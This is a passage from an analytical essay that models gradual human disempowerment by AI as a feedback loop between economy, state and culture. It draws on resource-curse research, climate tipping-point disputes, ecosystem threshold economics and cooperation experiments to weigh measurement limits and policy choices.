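A lognormal error can make a coupling weaker or stronger but never negative, so a modeller who uses one assumes that the coupling is positive. For the coupling from economy to state, that assumption rests mainly on the idea of fiscal dependence. Political scientists have tested a version of this idea on countries with oil. An oil state can fund itself without taxing many people, much as a future state might fund itself by taxing a few highly automated companies.

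Many studies found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies, a pattern researchers call the political resource curse. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that these studies compared countries that also differ in unobserved ways. They assembled data going back to 1800, used methods that allow for lasting differences between countries, and found no curse. Of 53 states that relied on natural resources, they counted 45 as helped by their resources or unaffected.

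Andersen and Ross then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often, and five times as often when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person counted as oil producers. They found the same pattern in statistical models that allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980.

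Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and began to keep the income. Most of Haber and Menaldo's 200 years therefore come from a time when the supposed cause was absent. Andersen and Ross also criticise the count of 45 states because it has no comparison group. The oil states became somewhat more democratic, but other states democratised much more.

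Their reanalysis is persuasive on the timing, and the break fits the mechanism better than a constant effect would. The explanation is harder to prove because much else changed around 1980. In *Politics of the resource curse*, a review of the field, Ross still sees many unresolved puzzles and thinks progress depends on finding new data, including data from within countries. The evidence also concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, whereas the chain model requires an estimate of whether people who already have influence over a state would lose it. An established democracy that finds oil may behave differently.

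If the coupling did change, averaging over history gives the wrong value for the present. Suppose it was zero for 175 years and 0.8 for the next 30. The average is 0.12, which would put the loop gain at 0.07 instead of 0.504. AI might also strengthen the coupling in some countries and not in others. Governments that can tax AI companies could resemble the oil states after 1980. If the profits go abroad, governments would have no new income to replace their citizens' taxes, and would be more like the oil states of the 1950s.

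Doubt about the sign of the coupling from economy to state lowers the risk of runaway only modestly. If there is a 20% chance that the coupling is zero or slightly negative, the chance that the gain exceeds 1 falls from 5.7% to 4.5%. A coupling that is in fact negative has a larger effect. At −0.2, the loop becomes balancing, with a gain of −0.13, and reduces the effect of outside pressure by about a tenth instead of doubling it.

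### Can recovery speed reveal the gain?

Since the couplings are so hard to measure, it is tempting to skip them and watch how the whole system recovers from ordinary disturbances. The slower recovery near a gain of 1, called *critical slowing down*, shows up in data as *autocorrelation*, the degree to which each year's deviation from normal resembles the last. If the slowest pattern of recovery dominates the fluctuations, the autocorrelation of annual data in the chain model is

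$$\varphi = e^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{1-g^{1/3}}{\tau}$$

with τ in years. For τ = 5 years:

| Loop gain g | Autocorrelation from one year to the next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.504 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

As the gain goes from 0 to 1, φ changes by only 0.18. The standard error of an estimate of φ from n observations is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), so 30 years of perfect annual measurements would give 0.96 ± 0.10 at the 95% level. The lower end, 0.86, corresponds to a gain of about 0.01, or almost no feedback, and the upper end is above 1, which means runaway.

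Short records also bias the estimate downwards by roughly (1 + 3φ)/n, which is 0.13 here. A researcher who did not correct for this bias would typically estimate about 0.83 and conclude that there was hardly any feedback.

Collecting monthly data over the same 30 years barely reduces the uncertainty about the recovery rate, which depends mainly on how many recovery times the record covers. At g = 0.504 the recovery time is about 24 years, so the record covers little more than one. Distinguishing 0.96 from 1.00 at the 95% level would take nearly 200 years of data, and the couplings would have to stay the same throughout.

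Even a perfectly known recovery rate wouldn't determine the loop gain g, because a society can also recover slowly when its individual sectors are slow to recover. The rate is the same for g = 0.504 with a sector recovery time τ of 5 years, g = 0.21 with τ = 10 years, and g = 0.77 with τ = 2 years. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to know how fast each sector recovers when the others are held fixed, which is as hard to measure as the couplings.

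Most work on early-warning signals looks for a rising trend in autocorrelation or fluctuation size, which doesn't require knowing τ. But the trend is small. If the gain rose from 0.504 to 0.8 between one 30-year period and the next, the autocorrelation would rise by less than 0.03. Hastings and colleagues note that many early-warning methods need longer and better data than ecologists have, and records of people's influence over institutions are no better than ecologists' data.

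False alarms are also possible. If shocks last longer, for example because political crises drag on, autocorrelation rises without any change in the loop. Larger shocks also make fluctuations larger, even if the loop stays the same.

Climate science has a prominent dispute about how much such signals can predict. In 2023, Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures since 1870 to estimate that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. The following year, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued that the uncertainties were too large to estimate a date. When they applied the same method using different temperature data and different ways of inferring the circulation from them, the estimates ranged from 2050 to beyond the year 8000.

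The range of 2025 to 2095 allowed for random fluctuations but assumed, among other things, that the temperatures track the circulation, that the circulation is approaching a fold, and that the pressure on it rises steadily. The critics got a much wider spread by varying what the first range had held fixed. They showed that this method can't date the circulation's collapse, not that the circulation is safe.

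### When the equation itself is wrong

The usual margin of error leaves out errors in a model's form, as opposed to its parameters. For example, Park and colleagues reported thresholds of AI capability from 0.82 to 0.92 after varying the parameters but not the equations.

The chain model shows how much this can matter. Add a term of ±0.5E² to the economy's equation, so that at equilibrium

$$E = a + gE \pm 0.5\,E^2$$

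With the minus sign, the feedback weakens as the loss grows, perhaps because people notice and resist. This is the case Zaliapin and Ghil had in mind. The loss stays finite even at g = 1, where a pressure of 0.10 leads to a loss of 0.45. With the plus sign, the feedback strengthens as people become less able to resist, and the model has a fold. Under the same pressure, the lower equilibrium disappears once g exceeds 0.55, far below the linear model's threshold of 1.

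These models are hard to distinguish using data on small losses. At a loss of 0.1, the extra term is 0.005, a tenth of the feedback, while the error in the gain is more than four times as large. The next table compares the models under a pressure of 0.10, with the same couplings and errors as before. Its last row replaces the curved term with the second loop from economy to state and back, with s = 0.5 and the same relative error. The last column assumes that researchers have ten times as much data but the same best estimates.

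| Model | Economic loss at the best estimates | Chance that the loss never settles | The same with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0.20 | 5.7% | practically zero |
| Feedback weakens with loss | 0.17 | zero | zero |
| Feedback strengthens with loss | 0.28 | 42% | 25% |
| Second loop added | 1.04 | about 40% | about 18% |

With ten times the data, a team using the original chain would report that runaway was practically impossible, while a team using the same data and the strengthening feedback would put the chance at one in four. More data of the same kind make each team more confident in its own answer but do little to settle which model is right. Combining the four rows into one probability would require weighting the models, and the weights would have to come from judgement because the data on small losses can't supply them.

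The climate dispute had the same problem. To show that curvature matters, Zaliapin and Ghil used a simple model in which ice reflects sunlight. It has two stable climates, one like the present and one frozen, with an unstable equilibrium about 10°C below the present one. Roe and Baker replied that the model puts today's average temperature at 300 kelvin (27°C) and would be unstable at the real figure of 288 kelvin (15°C). Zaliapin and Ghil answered that they wanted to illustrate a qualitative effect and could easily tune the parameters. Both points are fair, but a model tuned to fit the present may still be wrong about where its fold is.

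Climate scientists can at least compare such models with evidence from ice ages and warm periods. For lost influence, the useful evidence would come from places where people have already lost a lot of it. At a loss of 0.4, the extra term is 0.08 and the linear feedback is 0.20, so a careful comparison might reveal the extra term's sign. The second loop needs a different test, such as finding countries where culture stayed independent while the state lost its dependence on citizens, and checking whether people's economic influence fell anyway.

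## When a threshold's location changes the decision

The chance that the chain model's loss never settles is 5.7% or 42%, depending on the equation. Doing more research to locate the threshold more precisely before acting helps only if some plausible finding would change the decision, and often none would.

Suppose an action costs 1 and fully prevents a loss L that would follow if the loop ran away. With the estimated 5.7% chance of a runaway, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.057L, so acting has the lower expected cost once L exceeds about 17.6. At L = 10, an official who wants the lowest expected cost waits, and that expected cost is 0.57. An official who knew the true gain would act only if it was above 1, which lowers the expected cost to 0.06, so perfect knowledge is worth the difference, 0.51. At L = 50, an official without that knowledge acts, at a cost of 1. Perfect knowledge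 is then worth 0.94, because 94% of the time it would show that the action was unnecessary.

Real studies give imperfect knowledge. The next table assumes that researchers learn one of the three couplings exactly and that the other two stay as uncertain as before.

| Loss L | Best choice now | Worth of perfect knowledge | Chance that learning one coupling reverses the choice | Worth of learning it |
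|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | wait | 0.51 | 18% | 0.17 |
| 50 | act | 0.94 | 43% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | act | 0.94 | 5% | 0.03 |

At L = 50, the official should stop acting if the chance of runaway falls below 2%, which happens if the coupling is just 4% weaker than estimated. At L = 1,000, the chance has to fall below 0.1%, which requires the coupling to be a third weaker than estimated. A measurement is most useful when the stakes are near break-even. If the possible loss is enormous, measuring a coupling before acting probably won't change the decision.

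The form of the equation can matter more than any coupling. At L = 10, the original chain implies waiting, but the version in which feedback strengthens as the loss grows implies acting, because 42% of 10 is 4.2, well above 1. At L = 50, every version implies acting except the one in which feedback weakens and runaway is impossible. Research that showed whether feedback weakens or strengthens would therefore be useful at both values of L.

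There is no agreed method for combining these versions into one probability. Decision analysts call this *deep uncertainty*, and Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, studied it with a simulated lake that turns cloudy past an unknown pollution threshold. A strategy that maximised expected utility under a single assumed set of probabilities did much worse on every objective, including the economic ones, when they changed the assumptions. They recommend looking for strategies that perform acceptably under many assumptions. In the example with L = 50, the loss from acting is 1 whichever equation is right. The loss from waiting is 0 if feedback weakens, 2.8 on average in the original chain and 21 if feedback strengthens.

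### When an action only shifts the odds

Most policies would move society a little further from a threshold rather than prevent the whole loss, and their value depends on how well people know where the threshold is. The blog Pannell Discussions gives an example from environmental management. If the threshold is known and lies between 0.49 and 0.51, holding a variable at 0.49 instead of letting it rise to 0.51 prevents the bad outcome entirely. If the threshold is uncertain, the same action lowers the probability of the bad outcome by only 4%.

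The chain model behaves similarly. Suppose a measure lowers the loop gain by 10%, from 0.504 to 0.454. The table gives the measure's value at L = 50 for different errors in the couplings, counting only the benefit from a lower chance of runaway.

| Log standard deviation of each coupling | Chance of runaway without the measure | Chance with it | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.004% | practically zero | 0.002 |
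| 0.25 | 5.7% | 3.4% | 1.14 |
| 0.50 | 21.4% | 18.1% | 1.69 |
| 1.00 | 34.6% | 32.4% | 1.11 |
| 2.00 | 42.2% | 41.0% | 0.59 |

If the measure costs 1, it is worth taking only in the three middle rows. In the first row, runaway is so unlikely that there is almost nothing to prevent. In the last row, runaway is most likely, but the measure isn't worth taking because the true gain is probably too far above or below 1 for a 10% cut to make a difference.

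Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, proved that this can happen in a more realistic model of a lake. Each year the lake keeps a share B of its phosphorus and receives more from nature and from people. If the total passes a threshold, the lake bed releases an extra amount. The manager values pollution l because farms and towns profit from it, but dislikes the resulting stock X, so that the benefit each year is kl − X². If the manager is sure which side of the threshold the lake will be on, the best expected stock is the same on both sides:

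$$X_{\text{target}} = \frac{k}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\delta} - B\right)$$

where δ is the weight given to next year's benefits relative to this year's. Brozović and Schlenker define precaution as the amount by which the manager aims below this target. As the manager becomes less sure where the threshold is, precaution can first increase, because a cut in pollution might now prevent a crossing. With enough uncertainty it falls again, because the threshold could be almost anywhere and any affordable cut hardly changes the odds.

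Other economists had found that uncertainty always makes a manager more careful. Brozović and Schlenker explain that some of those models treated crossing the threshold as a one-time penalty, whereas in theirs it changes how the lake behaves. De Zeeuw and Zemel (2011), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, also attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about the damage. The lake in Brozović and Schlenker's 2007 model can also recover, and they presume that a manager would have even more reason to avoid a threshold that is hard to reverse.

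The later journal version, Brozovic and Schlenker's *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011), concludes that regulators with the same goals and the same model can correctly reach opposite policies if they started with different beliefs about the uncertainty. Some want to cut pollution at once until scientists know more, while others want no costly cuts until then. Officials who disagree about AI may be in the same position. An official who believes the 0.50 row of the table above and one who believes the 2.00 row would make opposite choices, although both think runaway is a serious possibility.

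### Whether anyone can change the risk

Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, analysed how the threat of a sudden change should affect the use of a resource such as a fishery. Without the threat, the best policy is the standard one of fishing until the growth that one more unit of stock would add equals the discount rate r. If a stock s grows by s(1 − s) a year and r is 5%, then 1 − 2s = 0.05, which gives a stock of 0.475.

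The threat changes this in four ways, depending on what happens to the fish and on whether fishing affects the risk:

| | Fishing doesn't affect the risk | A larger stock lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stock dies | fish more | could go either way |
| The stock survives but grows more slowly | no change | fish less |

A fixed 5% annual risk that all the fish die acts like an extra 5% on the discount rate. The best stock falls to 0.45, because there is less point in saving fish that may not survive. In the bottom right case the manager should hold back. For example, suppose the annual risk is 0.1(1 − s) and the change would cut the number of fish the water can support by a quarter. The best stock then rises to about 0.50. (These risks are invented.)

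Gradual disempowerment mostly resembles the bottom right case if the stock stands for the influence people still have. Past a threshold, people become worse at regaining influence rather than losing all of it at once, and the risk depends on how much they have already given up. That is a fairly good argument for precaution, but only for people acting together. A single firm deciding whether to replace its staff can hardly affect the overall risk, so the left-hand column applies to it. The firm has no reason to hold back, and may as well hurry if it expects to lose everything anyway.

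### Learning from a system that hasn't tipped yet

People can take a threshold into account before they know where it is. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, added unknown tipping points to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. The model's policymaker learns about a threshold's location by observing the climate's response in each period. In the model, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

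This kind of learning works well if tipping becomes visible soon after the threshold is crossed. If the climate then passes a certain temperature and nothing happens, the threshold must be higher. The inference is much weaker for a system that tips slowly, as the saturating model does just above its threshold. Officials who took years without visible change as evidence of safety would raise their estimate of the threshold after society had already crossed it.

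Careful learning can cause a collapse, as a lake study by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003) shows. *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning* (Bond and Loomis, 2008) explains that the manager in that study weighs two theories, one in which the lake bed never releases phosphorus and one in which it always does. The manager updates the odds every year and chooses the best level of pollution for those odds. While the lake is clear, the evidence favours the first theory. If each clear year is twice as likely under that theory (an invented figure), a manager who starts at even odds is over 99% sure of it after seven years. The manager therefore allows more pollution, and the lake turns cloudy. The evidence then favours the second theory, so the manager cuts pollution, the lake recovers and the cycle starts again.

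Brozović and Schlenker object that the lake collapses because the manager is never allowed to consider that a threshold exists. They are right that maximising expected benefits is not itself the flaw, because a manager who gave some weight to a threshold would have stayed more cautious. But policymakers can also overlook a threshold. If they ask only whether AI is harmless or ruinous, and check the answer against data from years when people still have most of their influence, they will become steadily more confident that it is harmless.

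Bond and Loomis gave their own manager a better set of theories, which put the threshold at either 0.2 or 0.7. The manager could also experiment by choosing a different level of pollution from the one that looked best, to learn which threshold was right. Some experimentation was worthwhile over a wide range of conditions, but the expected benefits were small, and the actual benefits could depend heavily on which theory was true. A society would have less to gain from such an experiment, because it might not recover from crossing a threshold the way the lake does.

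### Cooperation when the threshold is unknown

A firm that can't change the overall risk alone might still agree to hold back if others do. Economists have used laboratory games to study whether an uncertain threshold makes such agreements harder. Each player in a group receives some money and chooses how much of it to invest in preventing a catastrophe. If the group's total investment falls short of a threshold, everyone suffers a large loss.

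Earlier studies found that uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation collapse. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested in the laboratory the theoretical prediction that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty about the threshold is below a certain level and fails above it.

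An invented example shows where such a line comes from. Ten countries would each lose 20 in a catastrophe, and a unit of prevention costs 1. They know only that the required total lies somewhere in a range w units wide, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, so

$$\text{gain to the country that pays} = \frac{20}{w}, \qquad \text{gain to all ten} = \frac{200}{w}$$

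If w is below 20, a country gains more than the 1 it spends on another unit of prevention, so it has its own reason to keep contributing when the others do, as long as its whole share costs less than the 20 it would lose. If w is between 20 and 200, the ten countries would gain together from more prevention, but each would rather leave it to the others. If w is above 200, another unit costs more than all ten together would gain from it. Better science changes what countries do in this game only if it moves w across 20 or 200. Narrowing the range from 150 to 50 would help a planner a great deal, but each country would still have the same reason to free-ride.

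The experiments fit the general prediction. According to the review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups can coordinate and avoid the catastrophe when they know the threshold, but almost always fail when they don't. Players' proposals, pledges and payments are closely related when the threshold is known, but when it is uncertain, players pledge less than they propose and pay less than they pledge. Wishful thinking may add to the problem. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes earlier experiments in which people who were unsure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it and take too much. But it points out that in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, the incentive to free-ride is enough to make cooperation collapse without any such bias.

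For AI, the uncertainty about a threshold's location is almost certainly too large to sustain cooperation. Even with coupling errors that would be very small for this subject, the 95% range for one coupling's threshold ran from 0.89 to 3.57. Cooperation might be easier than in the game because only a few companies and countries develop the most advanced AI, and they can watch one another more easily than ten strangers in a laboratory can. But a company's owners would bear only a small part of a loss of human influence and might even profit from it, whereas in the game every player loses.

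Early-warning signals could in principle narrow the uncertainty enough to restore cooperation, and researchers have begun to test this idea in similar games. The idea is less promising for disempowerment, because distinguishing a loop gain of 0.504 from one of 1 would take nearly 200 years of annual data.

### Does talk of tipping points mislead?

Some climate scientists think talk of tipping points distracts from better reasons to act. Robert Kopp and colleagues warn in a paper that the idea does little to encourage action by the public or policymakers, according to Climatewire's *Climate ‘Tipping Point’ Language Doesn’t Spur Action* (2024). How and when the climate might cross such thresholds is still very uncertain, and people may not respond to a threshold that nobody can locate.

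The chain model gives some support to this criticism. Losses already grow considerably as the gain approaches 1. Above the threshold, reducing the gain from 1.2 to 1.08 doesn't stop the runaway, but it lengthens the doubling time from 11 relaxation times to 27. A threshold encourages people to think, wrongly, that losses below it are tolerable and that action beyond it is pointless.

The laboratory games provide evidence for the other side. Groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate less than groups facing a known one, but more than groups with no threshold. The review of those games therefore suggests that climate negotiations have benefited from aiming to avoid "dangerous" rather than "gradual" climate change. The economist Diekert likewise notes that a catastrophic threshold may help people coordinate when no central authority can make them.

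This evidence doesn't refute Kopp and colleagues, who are concerned with how people respond to the phrase "tipping point". The games show how people respond to an incentive, because the players' payoffs contained a threshold. A government could accept both points by including a possible threshold in its calculations while explaining its policy in terms of losses that people can already see. That seems especially sensible for disempowerment, since the evidence that a threshold exists is much weaker than for ice sheets or lakes.

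### Slowing the development of frontier AI

In 2026, several proposals called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI systems. In the running models, a slowdown makes the outside pressure rise more slowly but doesn't change any coupling. If the pressure eventually reaches the same level, the saturating model ends in the same state, only later. A slowdown can change the outcome if institutions have a critical rate, or if people use the extra time to strengthen their position.

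How much a slowdown helps may depend on how long regulation takes. Suppose a harmful trend doubles every three years, and a slowdown would lengthen the doubling time to five years. A new law with a lag of 6.6 years can stabilise only trends that take more than about 4.6 years to double, so it would work only with the slowdown. If officials can respond in one year by adjusting an existing law, they could stabilise the trend without the slowdown. If the trend doubles every year, the same proportional slowdown lengthens the doubling time to about 20 months, which is still far too fast for a new law. Knowing the lag would change the decision in some of these cases, and the lag is much easier to measure than a loop gain.

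A temporary slowdown could also give researchers time to learn before society makes a more lasting choice, but for that purpose it can't be worth more than what they learn. If society can't tip during the slowdown and researchers use it to measure one coupling exactly, the slowdown is worth up to 0.17 at L = 10, 0.27 at L = 50 and only 0.03 at L = 1,000. At the highest stakes, society should take the full action immediately rather than pause to study whether to take it. That assumes a full action exists. If nobody yet knows how to protect people's influence, a slowdown can be worth far more because it gives people time to find out.

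Companies could also free-ride on an agreement to slow down. If they agreed to stop at the point where AI becomes dangerous, each could argue for a different point, and the experiments suggest that they would promise less than they proposed and then do less than they promised. A rule that companies and outsiders can check, such as a limit on how fast training runs may grow, avoids a dispute over where that point is, even if the limit is partly arbitrary. Companies would still have an incentive to cheat, so the agreement would need monitoring and penalties.

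### Measures that help wherever the threshold lies

Some measures reduce losses on both sides of a threshold, and officials can assess them without knowing where it is. The table shows the effect of a 10% cut in loop gain in the chain model.

| Loop gain before the cut | Lasting loss per unit of pressure, before and after | Reduction in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.504 | 2.0 to 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 5.0 to 3.6 | 29% |
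| 0.95 | 20 to 6.9 | 66% |
| 1.2 | no limit | runaway slows by more than half |

The cut also helps if the linear model is wrong. Under a pressure of 0.10, it reduces the economic loss by 7% in the version where feedback weakens as the loss grows and by 17% in the version where feedback strengthens.

Governments could cut the gain by keeping public revenue dependent on many citizens, or by protecting broadcasters and schools from political control. They could also speed up recovery, for example by keeping enough trained staff to run an office without AI. Faster regulation has some value whenever the problem is growing. Many of these measures have ordinary benefits too. Trained staff, for instance, can also keep an office running through a power cut or a software failure.

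A measure that helps in every case may still not always be worth adopting. With a gain of 0.504 and a pressure of 0.10, the 10% cut saves only 0.019 units of economic influence. If it required governments to give up large gains in productivity, many people would reasonably refuse. Some sensible precautions also work without weakening the loop. De Zeeuw and Zemel compare preventing a sudden change with adapting to it, and give a criterion for whether to adapt promptly, later or not at all.

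### The case for waiting

Early action is certain to have drawbacks, and a 5.7% chance of runaway means a 94% chance that runaway would not have happened even without it. People may get medicines, cheaper services and scientific discoveries later or not at all. Officials who act early also know less about where to act. A government might spend years supporting an independent press before learning that the loop between economy and state runs away by itself, and that the government should have changed how it raised taxes. Responding strongly to old figures can also cause swings.

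Runaway is slow near the threshold, which is another reason for patience. If a loss takes 55 years to double, as in the earlier example with a gain of 1.2, it grows little while a government waits five years for better evidence.

Whether to measure one coupling before acting depends on how much of the danger becomes impossible to prevent during the study. At L = 50, waiting for the result is better than acting at once if that share is less than about a tenth. At L = 1,000, it has to be less than about 0.05%. Advocates of waiting therefore have a good case when losses are moderate and studies are short. If the loss would be far larger than the cost of preventing it, they need to show that almost all of the danger can still be prevented after the delay.

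Acting may also become harder or easier over time. At L = 50, waiting is a mistake if it makes acting more than about 50% harder, even if none of the danger becomes unavoidable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose the means to resist, which implies that acting will get harder. Jedlička expects growing grievance, which could make strong measures easier to pass later. Evidence about which of them is right could reverse the decision even if the threshold did not move.
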